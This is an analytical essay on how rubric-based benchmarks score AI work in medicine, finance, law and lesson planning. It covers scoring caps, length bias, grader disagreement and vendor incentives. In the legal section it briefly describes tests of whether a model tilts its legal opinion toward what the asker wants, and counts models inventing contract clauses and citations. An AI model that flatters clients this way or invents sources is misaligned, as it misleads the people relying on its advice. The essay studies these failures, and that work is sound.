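HealthBench no longer separates current models well. In November 2026, InclusionMed ran eight models on it, from flagships such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to much weaker systems such as Grok 4.3. InclusionMed then left HealthBench out of its index, which excludes any test on which the models' scores have a standard deviation of four points or less. The same models' scores differ widely on the index's four sets of tasks for healthcare professionals, where Opus 5.5 averaged 55.6 and Grok 4.3 averaged 24.1.

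The index now uses HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, and GPT-5.4 grades the responses. All ten of the index's leading models scored higher on patient communication (median 69.1) than on clinical decision-making (median 55.5), though the size of that gap is uncertain because there are few communication tasks. The median for safety and ethics was lower still, at 48.8, and individual models scored from 21.0 to 62.5. A single total would hide that a model can explain medicine well to patients and be much less reliable about what to do for them.

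### Many easy points and a few decisive ones

A rubric can give inadequate work a high score if most of its criteria concern things that competent writers get right. InclusionMed sorted 2,331 rubric items and checkpoints by what they assess. Medical accuracy accounted for 52%, medical safety for 9%, and gathering or clarifying information for another 9%. These are counts, not weights, and an inaccurate answer can also be dangerous. Even so, the points lost for the missing referral in the invented case would be set against points earned for many correct facts.

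Zheng and colleagues designed the scoring in ClinConsensus to keep answers from getting credit for scattered correct points. Each of the 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets fewer than ten scores zero. Credit then rises in equal steps, from about 5% for ten criteria to about 52% for 20 and 100% for all 30. The 11 models they tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule.

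Under the threshold, a missing emergency referral still counts the same as any other missed criterion. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

A *critical item* caps the score of any answer that misses it. Unlike a penalty, the cap doesn't weaken as the author adds easier criteria. If the cap for a missing referral were 40%, the woman's answer could not score higher than that, however accurate its explanations. The must-pass checks at Vals AI and the blockers in FrontierCode work similarly, and FrontierCode's cap is zero.

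Caps make the score depend heavily on a few verdicts, and graders may disagree on them. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the HealthBench cases about emergency referrals, slightly more than on cases in general. If a grader wrongly decides that an answer lacks a referral, the answer loses a few points under an ordinary rubric but most of its score under a capped one. Critical items therefore need more precise wording than the rest, and probably a second reader.

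Treating every item as critical also exaggerates small differences between models. In PhysicianBench, another test in InclusionMed's index, an agent works through a simulated patient record and passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint, though some checkpoints surely matter less to the patient than others. Opus 5.5 failed about 11% of the checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra about 13%, but Opus passed 61% of the cases and Astra 46%.

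### Longer answers collect more points

A grader with a checklist gives credit for each item it finds, so an answer that mentions everything has an advantage over one that includes only selected points. ClinConsensus shows how large this advantage may be. To set their threshold, Zheng and colleagues asked doctors to answer 285 of the cases and had other doctors grade the answers. The doctors' answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria (34%), and all 11 models scored higher.

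Busy doctors write down what they think the reader needs and leave out the rest, and the rubric counts an item they judged unnecessary the same as one they forgot. This is a more likely explanation for much of the gap than the models giving better advice, though they may have done so. The comparison also isn't exact, since doctors graded the doctors and GPT-5.1 graded the models. But Zheng and colleagues considered GPT-5.1 a strict grader and had already removed cases on which earlier models did well, so both the grading and the choice of cases should have worked against the models.

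HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for answer length, which seems to affect how the models compare. Before the adjustment, Opus 5.5 satisfied a larger weighted share of the criteria than GPT-6 Astra for accuracy (77% against 76%), completeness (84% against 74%) and practical usefulness (86% against 76%). After it, Astra scored higher on clinical decision-making, by 63.6 to 59.5. Longer answers from Opus would explain the reversal, but the two calculations also differ in other ways. Adjusting for length is crude because it deducts as much from a padded answer as from an equally long answer to a complicated case. A penalty for irrelevant material would be fairer, but someone would have to judge what is irrelevant.

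### When nobody wrote the criterion

Penalties and caps can apply only to issues on the rubric's list, and Anna's deadline might not have been on it. An answer can also contain a serious error that no criterion mentions. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* that their own rubrics do not check for false or unsupported material outside the list.

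The simplest way to find gaps in a rubric is to have an expert score the document and also judge it as a whole, for example by saying whether they would send it to the client, and then to look closely at cases where the two conflict. If an answer scores 90% and the expert would not send it, either the expert is being unreasonable or the rubric is missing a criterion. This brings back the problems of holistic grading, but they matter less here because the judgement is only used to flag cases for a second look. Another way is to look at what professionals include in their work without being told to, instead of relying on one author to anticipate everything.

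### Taking the criteria from finished work

In August 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud took the second approach in *FinProBench*. They built rubrics for 57 jobs in Chinese finance from 1,723 documents that practitioners had written. Their procedure has four stages.

1. They collect at least 20 documents for each job, from three or more institutions and over two or more years. The author of a document must hold roughly the job in question, which rules out academic papers and regulators' publications.
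2. A language model reads each document and notes its structure, depth of analysis and professional conventions. It keeps only features that appear in at least 60% of the documents. Analysts' reports from brokerages, for instance, always include a section on risks, even though the assignment may never ask for one.
3. The model turns these features into criteria worth one, two, three or five points, and adds penalties for catastrophic failures. A finished rubric has between 38 and 49 criteria, including a median of three penalties.
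4. The rubric then has to pass three checks. An automated one confirms, among other things, that it covers every explicit instruction. Next, graders apply it to documents of known quality, to see whether it separates the authentic document from deliberately degraded or clearly weaker versions and withholds points for superficial compliance. Finally, two graders must reach a kappa of at least 0.75. A rubric that fails goes back to the third stage.

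The check against degraded work is the most valuable part of this design because it tests whether the score falls when the work gets worse. Few of the other rubrics here had to pass such a test. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how often rubrics failed it or how far the scores fell. They used language models as the graders, and no practitioner graded the work independently.

They compared their rubrics, which were based on real work, with rubrics that a model wrote from the assignment alone, and measured how many standards from a held-back set of documents each covered. For 30 jobs with familiar kinds of document, such as research reports, the two sets of rubrics covered almost the same share, 90.7% and 89.2%. For 27 jobs with more specialised documents, the rubrics based on real work covered 99.1% and the model's covered 78.0%. A model can apparently predict what a typical research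 report contains more reliably than what an institution expects in its internal paperwork.

Requiring a feature to appear in 60% of documents selects for what is usual in a profession, which may differ from what is good. If one analyst in ten notices that a company's profits depend on a single expiring contract, the rule excludes that observation as a personal habit. A rubric built this way should help graders spot a missing risk section but give them little help in judging whether the section names the right risk.

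The demand for objective criteria has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues exclude the criterion "the analysis is deep and thorough" because a grader cannot verify it. Their acceptable alternative awards up to four points for listing four standard measures of an investment's risk and return. Two graders will agree on whether the measures are there, but an analyst could list all four without understanding what they imply for the client.

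The penalties also look weak. With the intended mix of weights, 40 positive criteria are worth about 70 or 80 points. If the heaviest penalty is five points, a catastrophic failure lowers the score by only six or seven percentage points.

Wang and colleagues released 20 complete tasks and compared the human document for each with the work of three AI agents. A rubric derived from a particular document will favour that document, so they used rubrics derived from other documents of the same type. The human documents averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the agents' averages ranged from 69.6 to 70.3, a difference too small to mean much with 20 tasks. The human documents scored higher on structure, accuracy of data and compliance, while Qoder, one of the agents, scored highest on depth of analysis as the rubric defines it.

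Professionals produced these documents in the course of their work and still missed about a quarter of the points on a rubric based on their own colleagues' habits. A document that scores 74 could therefore be perfectly adequate, and its shortfall from 100 is weak evidence about whether anyone could use it.

### Experts who write their own rubrics

In July 2026, Patel and colleagues ran a small test of whether scores would match if several experts each wrote a rubric for the same assignment. The test was a check on a benchmark built from business school cases, which describe a company's situation and ask students what it should do. One case asks whether a hospital should promote a brilliant division chief who does not fit its collaborative culture.

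The benchmark has 615 questions. For each one, a model uses the instructor's solution to write a rubric whose criteria all carry equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 88.4% of the criteria on average, but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Patel and colleagues describe such answers as strong drafts that still need review. Some instructors would no doubt accept an answer that missed one criterion, so the 49.6% figure understates how many answers were adequate.

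For the check, three people with experience grading business school work each received the same ten questions and AI answers. They wrote their own rubrics and scored the answers before seeing the automated versions. Their rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed in length by 3.6 items. Two graders' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other in only 14 of 30 comparisons (46.7%). The scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

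Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the scores alone don't show whether the graders wanted different things from an answer or read it differently. If the graders had swapped rubrics and graded again, the results would have separated these two explanations. The extreme case, with scores of 0% and 100%, suggests that the choice of criteria can matter a great deal, because careful readers using the same list seem unlikely to disagree that much.

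The automated score came within ten points of a human score in 40% of comparisons, only slightly less often than the humans matched each other. It was also 6.4 points higher on average. The graders nevertheless rated every automated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 96% of comparisons they considered it either closely aligned with their own or different but valid. Experts can evidently regard two rubrics as reasonable even when the two would give the same work different marks. A benchmark that publishes one score per answer relies on only one of those rubrics, and its error bars do not include the variation between them.

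### Agreement on smaller questions

The opposite approach gives everyone the same list and makes each item as simple as possible. In June 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google Research presented RubricsTree, which grades chatbots that give health advice using data from wearable devices and medical tests. It contains over 100 yes-or-no criteria, arranged as a tree with broad abilities at the top and specific checks at the ends of the branches. Eight health researchers and engineers and one experienced physician developed it after reviewing about 4,000 real user questions. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant branches, and another step scores the answer on the criteria in those branches.

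Each branch of the tree divides its weight equally among the branches below it, so whoever draws the tree decides which criteria count most without setting any weight by hand. If there are four main branches and one of them, safety, leads directly to ten criteria, each safety criterion is worth 2.5% of the total, while a criterion alone on its main branch is worth 25%.

Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree's scores with those of six human experts. The intraclass correlation was 0.876 and kappa was 0.787, compared with 0.291 and 0.431 for an older evaluator that judges answers by general principles. Only one of the six experts was a physician, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible source of bias, so these results are limited evidence of agreement with clinicians.

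A high correlation could mean that RubricsTree measures quality well, or only that its questions are easy to answer consistently. Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa for each criterion, which implies that the experts judged the same yes-or-no items as the model. If so, part of the agreement comes from the shared list, just as graders would agree about Anna's advice once their rubric included an item on the deadline. The differences between topics support this explanation. Kappa was 1.0 for questions about health data, where an expert can check a number, and 0.657 for medical explanations, where quality is harder to reduce to items.

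Consistency still matters, because an evaluator that contradicts itself can't measure anything. To find out whether the items together measure quality, researchers could ask physicians who have never seen the list whether they would let a patient act on each answer, then compare those judgements with the scores. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, but they did show models the tree before the models answered questions from HealthBench's hard subset, or used it to give feedback on a first draft. Scores rose by 19% to 66% relative to their starting values. The improvement carried over to criteria that other physicians had written, which is encouraging, though we would also expect this if both rubrics reward the same sort of thorough answer.

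The researchers' best evidence about quality comes from tests in which they deliberately damaged the information behind an answer and checked whether the score fell. When they gave the chatbot false health data, RubricsTree lowered the score in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the topic. When they removed instructions the chatbot needed, such as a clinician's restrictions or safety guidance, the score fell in only 63% to 76% of cases. For questions asking for advice, the average drop was about 1%. The older evaluator did worse in every comparison, and in nine of 16 it gave the damaged answers higher average scores than the originals, so an overall judgement by a language model can't easily replace the list.

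Removing an instruction doesn't always make an answer worse, so some of the unchanged scores may have been right. Others may have stayed the same because the system never applied the relevant criterion, even if an expert had already written it. The step that selects the criteria matched the experts' choices about 81% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may occasionally miss rare criteria that are critical for safety.

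## Legal memos: accuracy, analysis and professional polish

A legal memo answers a question that a partner or client has to act on, such as whether to sue, sign or settle. It sets out the facts and the law, applies the law to the facts, addresses the other side's arguments, and recommends what to do. A memo can be useless even if every case it cites is real, but public worry about AI memos has centred on invented cases, partly because anyone can check whether a case exists.

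Suppose a Texas software company wants to stop a former sales manager from working for a competitor in California, where she now lives. She signed a non-compete agreement in Texas, and a partner asks an associate whether the company can enforce it. The associate's memo cites six real Texas cases, describes each accurately and concludes that the agreement is probably enforceable. It never mentions that California law voids most non-competes, even if the employee signed in another state. The outcome may depend on which state's courts hear the dispute first, and the company could lose its best chance to enforce the agreement while the partner relies on the memo.

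A memo about the right jurisdiction can fail in other ways. It might omit that the manager took a customer list, which could give the company a trade secrets claim even if the non-compete is void. It might include only the manager's weakest argument, so that the partner first hears the strong one in court. Or it might describe both sides fairly without advising the partner what to do. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells the legal AI tool CoCounsel, adds that a memo might cite a real authority that does not support its point. A quick check of the citations would miss this failure too, but a careful reader can catch it by opening the case. The others are harder to catch because the reader has to know what the memo should have included.

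### Law students with and without AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people produce better legal work, and scored several qualities of that work separately. The researchers ran the randomised trial in October 2024 and released the results in March 2025, before journal publication. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* gives the details. The 127 participants were upper-level law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed six assignments: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent, then owned by vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them.

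The assignments were a client email, a memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, a persuasive letter about a non-compete, and an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). If every student finished, the graders had about 42 examples of each assignment from each of the three conditions. They graded without knowing which tool a student had used. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that they scored accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

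Each tool raised overall quality on four of the six assignments. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of roughly 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent. Both tools improved the memo, the motion and the complaint analysis. o1-preview also improved the letter, and Vincent the email, but neither improved the non-disclosure agreement. The gains varied across the five qualities.

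| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, organization, professionalism | Better on several assignments | Better on several assignments |
| Analysis | Better on three of six | No comparable gain reported |
| Accuracy | Better on the complaint analysis only | Mixed, and worse on one assignment |
| Hallucinations (4 without AI) | 11 | 3 |

Three of the five qualities describe how a document reads, so a student could get a better overall mark without giving better advice. That seems to have happened to some extent with Vincent. The improvement in analysis with o1-preview is probably real, though it covers only half the assignments. Graders could have mistaken polished prose for better reasoning, but Vincent also made the writing more polished without a similar rise in the marks for analysis.

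The exception for accuracy was the complaint assignment, where students could find everything they needed in one document. Most of the other assignments depended on law from elsewhere. A model given the whole complaint has less missing information to guess at.

The counts of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or sources, are too small to show much. In *Ready for Primetime*, vLex announced that its product Vincent "hallucinates even less than human researchers", but that claim depends on the difference between three hallucinations with Vincent and four without AI. Even the difference between four without AI and 11 with o1-preview could easily be luck. If o1-preview had no effect on the true rate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, and more often if one student's work contained several hallucinations.

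Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money, so the researchers had less reason than most authors in this field to favour a product. The students' opinions were a poor guide to the results. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent was better for quality, but o1-preview improved quality more.

Developers have released several generations of stronger models since October 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the trial with them. But better models may not help everyone. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz's later research found that stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, possibly because they were tired or deferred to it too readily.

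Schwarcz argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026) that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform similar lawyers without it. A law firm deciding whether to buy software would surely agree. But the trial can't show what the AI would have produced alone, because the students could correct its mistakes or add their own.

### The companies that test AI on legal work

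Benchmarks that test AI on its own, rather than students using it, come mostly from companies with products to sell. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, reported that its own models came first with 74%. Its lawyers built the tasks from time entries, the records lawyers keep of billable work, and wrote a weighted rubric for each task. The scoring works much like HealthBench's, with deductions for hallucinations, irrelevant material and the wrong tone. Harvey describes the score as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model completes. A separate source score measures how many of the model's correct statements come with an accurate source.

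Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models have since improved from about 60% to 90%. In one task, a model must separate out-of-court statements that US evidence law does not count as hearsay from those that are hearsay but still admissible. Early models often confused or reversed the two groups, but most now sort them correctly. Harvey also reworded some questions to see whether a model's legal opinion changed with the interests of the person asking. This test is useful for memos because a model that tells clients what they hope to hear will also tend to understate the other side's case.

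As scores approached the top of the scale, Harvey released a harder test. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced LAB, which has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria. For each task, a model gets a folder of client documents and a short instruction like one a partner might give an associate, and it passes only if its work meets every criterion.

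Vals AI sells evaluations, and its Vals Legal AI Report compares legal products with human lawyers. Scale AI and Mercor earn money by recruiting experts to produce data for AI developers, so, like Surge with its tax test, they benefit when a benchmark shows that models still have much to learn from experts. Scale's benchmark is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), and Mercor's is *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026).

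| | Who wrote the criteria | Cost of an error | Cost of a missed issue | Best legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigLaw Bench | Harvey's lawyers | Negative points | The points for that issue | About 90% (February 2026) |
| LAB | Legal experts, for Harvey | Failure, if a criterion covers it | Failure, if a criterion covers it | 27.1% of tasks (November 2026) |
| Vals legal research report | Vals, with industry feedback | Lower accuracy score | Often nothing, if the answer is still substantially correct | AI ahead of lawyers (October 2025) |
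| PRBench | Lawyers, for Scale | Up to 10 points off | Up to 10 points not earned | 50%, or 37% on the hardest half (November 2025) |
| APEX-Agents | Lawyers, for Mercor | Failure, if a criterion covers it | Failure, if a criterion covers it | 25.9% of law tasks (January 2026) |

The results from 2025 and January 2026 come from models that developers have since replaced. The percentages also measure different things, so 50% on PRBench is not a better result than 27.1% on LAB.

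Vals AI's *VLAIR* is the only report in the table that compares AI with lawyers on the same questions. It put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three legal AI products and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. All four products beat the lawyers (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*), and the products' scores were within four points of one another (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025).

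But most of the questions appear to have been direct ones with a single answer, as Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* points out. Vals scored whether an answer was substantially correct, whether citations supported it, and whether it was easy to understand, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. A response could do well on all three without anticipating a counter-argument or recommending anything. The AI products also struggled with questions involving several jurisdictions, which is where the non-compete memo went wrong. An earlier Vals study, from February 2025, covered other kinds of work. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that lawyers beat the AI tools at editing contracts and at research in company filings.

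Vendors choose whether to take part in the Vals reports, and those that expect a poor score have reason to stay out. At least one major vendor took part in the legal research study and then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The products with published scores may therefore be better than the average product on the market.

APEX-Agents tests whether a model can find the right answer in a large set of files, but only a few of its law tasks test whether it can write a full memo. The 160 law tasks use simulated projects with an average of 161 files, and experts estimated that a task would take a lawyer 2.4 hours on average. Only 20 of these tasks ask for a file, and the rest ask for a message. Across law, banking and consulting, the average final answer was between 166 and 472 tokens (pieces of words) depending on the model,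 or about a page at most. The rubrics are also short, with an average of 4.57 criteria per law task.

PRBench comes closest to separating adequacy from depth. It assigns 8 to 10 points to criteria that an answer must meet to address the question adequately, and 4 to 7 points to those that add depth, accuracy or completeness but are not strictly necessary. Its headline score adds the essential and optional points together, as HealthBench's does, although Scale could have reported how often models met all the essential criteria.

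### Three versions of one memo

One of LAB's tasks shows how much the choice of scheme matters. A buyer plans to acquire Crestview, a fictional software company, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which alter the contract or give the other party new rights if the company changes hands. The model must review the files and write a memo for the deal team and the board that identifies each risk, rates its severity and recommends what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues, one of which is that Crestview's Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a sale.

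One hypothetical memo misses the Pinnacle licence. A second finds all nine issues but leaves out one severity rating. A third meets every criterion but warns the board about a termination right that appears in none of the contracts.

To score them as BigLaw Bench would, suppose that each issue is worth ten points, including two for a severity rating, and that an invented clause subtracts ten. For LAB, suppose that six of the 57 criteria concern the Pinnacle licence. Only the totals of 57 criteria and nine issues come from Harvey.

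| Memo | BigLaw Bench method | LAB method |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the Pinnacle licence | 80/90 = 89% | 51 of 57 criteria: fail |
| Omits one severity rating | 88/90 = 98% | 56 of 57 criteria: fail |
| Invents a termination right | 80/90 = 89% | 57 of 57 criteria: pass |

The second memo is adequate because a partner could add the missing severity rating in a minute. The first is not, because the buyer may be paying for an exclusive licence that will stop being exclusive when the deal closes. The third contains an invented clause, which could lead the board to seek a waiver of a right that nobody has. LAB's method passes the third memo and fails the adequate one. The BigLaw Bench method ranks the adequate memo first, but a score of 89% makes the other two look nearly finished.

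Grupen and colleagues defend LAB's strictness by arguing that a report with eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". This is a good argument about the Pinnacle licence but a weak one about the severity rating. Harvey uses a softer standard in its legal research benchmark, where it treats many partly correct answers as useful, according to Snorkel AI, another company that recruits experts to produce data. The two standards are compatible because a lawyer doing research can follow up good citations even if the analysis is slightly wrong, but a board can't do much with a memo that leaves out a major risk.

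### How LAB's pass rates compare with its criteria

LAB's published results show the same contrast between meeting most criteria and passing. In May, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. By November, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with 27.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Harvey and Vals had since changed both the tasks and the software.

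Gemini met 96.3% of the criteria. If the private test has about 60 criteria per task, as the public one does, Gemini missed about two per task on average, or three in each task it failed. If the misses were random, it would have passed only about 10% of tasks. Its higher pass rate suggests the misses are concentrated in certain tasks. Without knowing which criteria it missed, a reader can't tell whether the failed memos resemble the one without the Pinnacle licence or the one without a severity rating.

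All-or-nothing grading also magnifies mistakes in the rubric. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set of 120 tasks because no answer could satisfy them. Under LAB's rule, those criteria could have made up to 17 tasks impossible to pass. The ranking is also somewhat uncertain, because the second-placed model, Muse Ember, scored 25%, only two and a half tasks behind Gemini.

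Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of LAB, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which addresses the problem of invented clauses. Graders compare each piece of work with the source documents, and any hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point reduces the task's score to zero. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 has the highest score, at 20.8%.

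This check probably changes the ranking a good deal. In the version with the check, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 serious hallucinations per task and scored 15.0%, compared with 16.3% in the Vals version. Meta's Muse Wonder averaged 0.89 and scored 10.0%, compared with 23.8% in the Vals version. The two versions also use different judges and software, which must explain some of the differences, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher with the check despite averaging 0.75 serious hallucinations. Some leading models now rarely invent anything important in a legal document, while others do so in a large share of their work.

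### Whether lawyers recognise the better memo

All these scores assume that a good rubric gives better work a higher score and that competent lawyers would apply it the same way. PRBench offers some evidence on the second assumption. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of its criteria, but when two experts judged whether answers to 101 law and finance questions met the criteria, their kappa was only 0.589. Lawyers can therefore agree that a memo should explain the main risk and still disagree about whether a particular paragraph does.

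Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested both assumptions on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgement and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, scored each answer with Harvey's rubric for some tasks and chose the better answer from each pair for others. GDPval also uses pairwise comparison for its legal tasks.

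The rubrics hardly distinguished the levels. The higher-level answer scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, answers from different levels earned the same points. The lawyers did better when they compared answers directly, choosing the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. They were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement instead of 4.7. But their agreement was modest. A lawyer's choice of level matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, though they usually saw different versions of the answers.

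These results are more credible because they are unfavorable to Harvey's rubrics, even though Harvey supplied the tasks and one of its employees co-wrote the paper. But there is little evidence that the "excellent" answers were better than the "good" ones. It consists mainly of the instructions to Claude, one experienced attorney's review of the method, and another AI model's preference for the excellent answer 69 times out of 100. The rubrics may have missed differences in quality that were small to begin with.

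Length may also explain much of the lawyers' preferences, because the excellent answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and asked lawyers to choose again. They estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without the effect of length, the lawyers would have picked the higher-level answer only about 56% of the time, barely more often than the rubrics did. That correction may be too large, since a memo needs more space to address a second jurisdiction or a serious counter-argument. A fairer test would use pairs of equal length in which only one memo covers an issue that matters to the client.

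## Lesson plans: complete on paper, shallow in the classroom

A lesson plan is harder to judge on paper than a legal memo, which a partner can read and act on the same afternoon. Graders can tell how well a plan works only when a class works through it, and most see only the document. In an autumn 2024 survey, Education Week (2025) found that 38% of US teachers were using AI to plan lessons.

### What a teacher needs from a plan

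Suppose an eighth-grade teacher in Massachusetts asks a chatbot for a lesson on the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, and Shays' Rebellion, an uprising of indebted farmers that began in 1786. Every sentence in the plan is true, and it has all the headings she expects: an objective, a warm-up, a presentation, a group activity, an exit question and homework.

She needs content that explains events as well as describing them accurately. If the presentation leaves out the farmers' debts and taxes, students will learn that a crowd shut down some courthouses but not why. She also needs a plan at the right level. If it gives 13-year-olds the Articles themselves, in eighteenth-century legal prose, the class could spend the whole period on vocabulary.

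The plan should also give students something worth thinking about. If students copy the weaknesses of the Articles from a slide onto a worksheet, they haven't analysed anything, even if the plan labels the activity "group analysis". Finally, the teacher needs to find out who has understood. If the exit question is "Name two weaknesses of the Articles" and the slide is still on the wall, even students who haven't understood can copy the right answer.

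A better plan might give students a farmer's petition and a merchant's complaint and ask them whether the state should have granted debt relief. Each student would then explain in writing why the rebellion strengthened the case for a new constitution. This plan could have the same headings as the first.

A veteran history teacher could turn the weak plan into a good lesson with a few minutes' thought, but a new teacher covering the topic for the first time might not notice that anything was missing.

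### What 310 civics plans asked students to do

One way to measure depth is to classify the thinking each activity requires. Bloom's taxonomy, which dates from 1956 and took its current form in 2001, sorts thinking into six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new. Educators usually call the first three lower-order thinking and the last three higher-order.

*Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) applied the taxonomy to 310 AI-generated plans containing 2,230 activities. The researchers had asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot in August 2024 for lessons on the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum.

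| Level | What students do | Example from the plans | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recall facts or listen to them | Say what they already know about elections | 45% |
| Understand | Explain ideas | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 21% |
| Apply | Use information in a new situation | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 24% |
| Analyse | Draw connections among ideas | Examine how political cartoons portray civic life | 4% |
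| Evaluate | Justify a judgement | Assess Native American influence on US government from documents | 1% |
| Create | Produce something original | Invent a conflict between federal and state protections | 4% |

Two-thirds of the activities required only recall or basic understanding. The study's main figure, that 90% were lower-order, also includes the "apply" activities. Some of those were debates on issues the teacher assigned. A student preparing for a debate may well have to weigh evidence, so another team could reasonably have classified some of these debates as higher-order.

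The percentages also count every activity equally, whether it is a five-minute icebreaker or a half-hour discussion of documents. The plans averaged about seven activities each. An excellent lesson might open with recall, present some facts, spend most of the period on one hard question and close with a summary, yet only a small share of its activities would count as higher-order.

However, by the study's counts, most of these plans had no higher-order activity in class. Trust and colleagues found 140 such activities outside homework and extension work, so even if no plan had more than one, at least 170 of the 310 plans had none. This is stronger evidence of shallowness than the 90% figure, though it still depends on how the researchers classified the debates.

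Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson produced plans that would have kept students busier without making them think much harder. With that request, the share of Gemini's activities that only required remembering fell from 61% to 43%, but the share that had students create something also fell, from 9% to 8%. The plans' own labels didn't show how demanding an activity was, either. The researchers classed a "Group Activity and Analysis" in one of ChatGPT's plans as understanding, because students only answered questions about a document and discussed it.

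Bloom's taxonomy describes the type of thinking and doesn't assess the content. A class could evaluate a bad source or create a poster full of errors, and the activity would still count as higher-order. To assess content, the researchers looked at how far the plans covered different groups' experiences, and found no such coverage in 94% of activities. Many of the 53 standards don't call for it, so that figure alone is weak evidence about quality. But one standard was about civil rights and equal protection for race, gender and disability, and ChatGPT's plan for it never mentioned the Americans with Disabilities Act, which a civics teacher would surely expect to see.

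### What the civics study lacks

The prompts were very short. Trust and colleagues first asked ten local history teachers what they would type. The study's examples of typical requests named a grade, and one also specified a 43-minute class period. The researchers' prompt was "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the name of the standard. It left out the students' age and the length of the lesson, so the study can't show whether the chatbots would have adapted a plan to the class if given those details. It does show what a hurried teacher might get, and only two of the ten teachers said they would ask for a revision.

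The coding has weaknesses too. Two researchers coded the plans, the other two checked the codes, and all four settled their differences by discussion. They did not report a kappa or any other measure of how often they had agreed beforehand. When a section offered several tasks, they recorded only the most demanding. In Gemini's plans, 85% of extension and homework activities were higher-order, compared with 9% of in-class activities. The recording rule probably explains part of this gap, because Gemini often listed several tasks under "extension".

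The study's biggest gap is that it includes no plans written by teachers, so it can't show whether a 10% share of higher-order activities is unusually low or about normal. Research that Trust and colleagues cite gives reason to suspect it is about normal. One earlier study found that first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest cognitive level, and others rated material on Teachers Pay Teachers, a popular online marketplace for lessons, as low to moderate in quality.

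In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten experienced teacher educators rated social studies lesson plans without knowing who had written them, and they preferred ChatGPT's to those of trainee teachers. *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that there were three plans of each kind and that the AI plans did better on organization and lesson design.

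Ten raters can rate those six plans fairly reliably, but we can't learn much from six plans about ChatGPT or trainees in general. Even a ranking with all three AI plans above all three human ones would occur by chance one time in 20. Trainees are also easy to beat. Still, the result is compatible with the civics study, because a well-organized plan can ask very little of students.

### Thirty lesson resources and a blind panel

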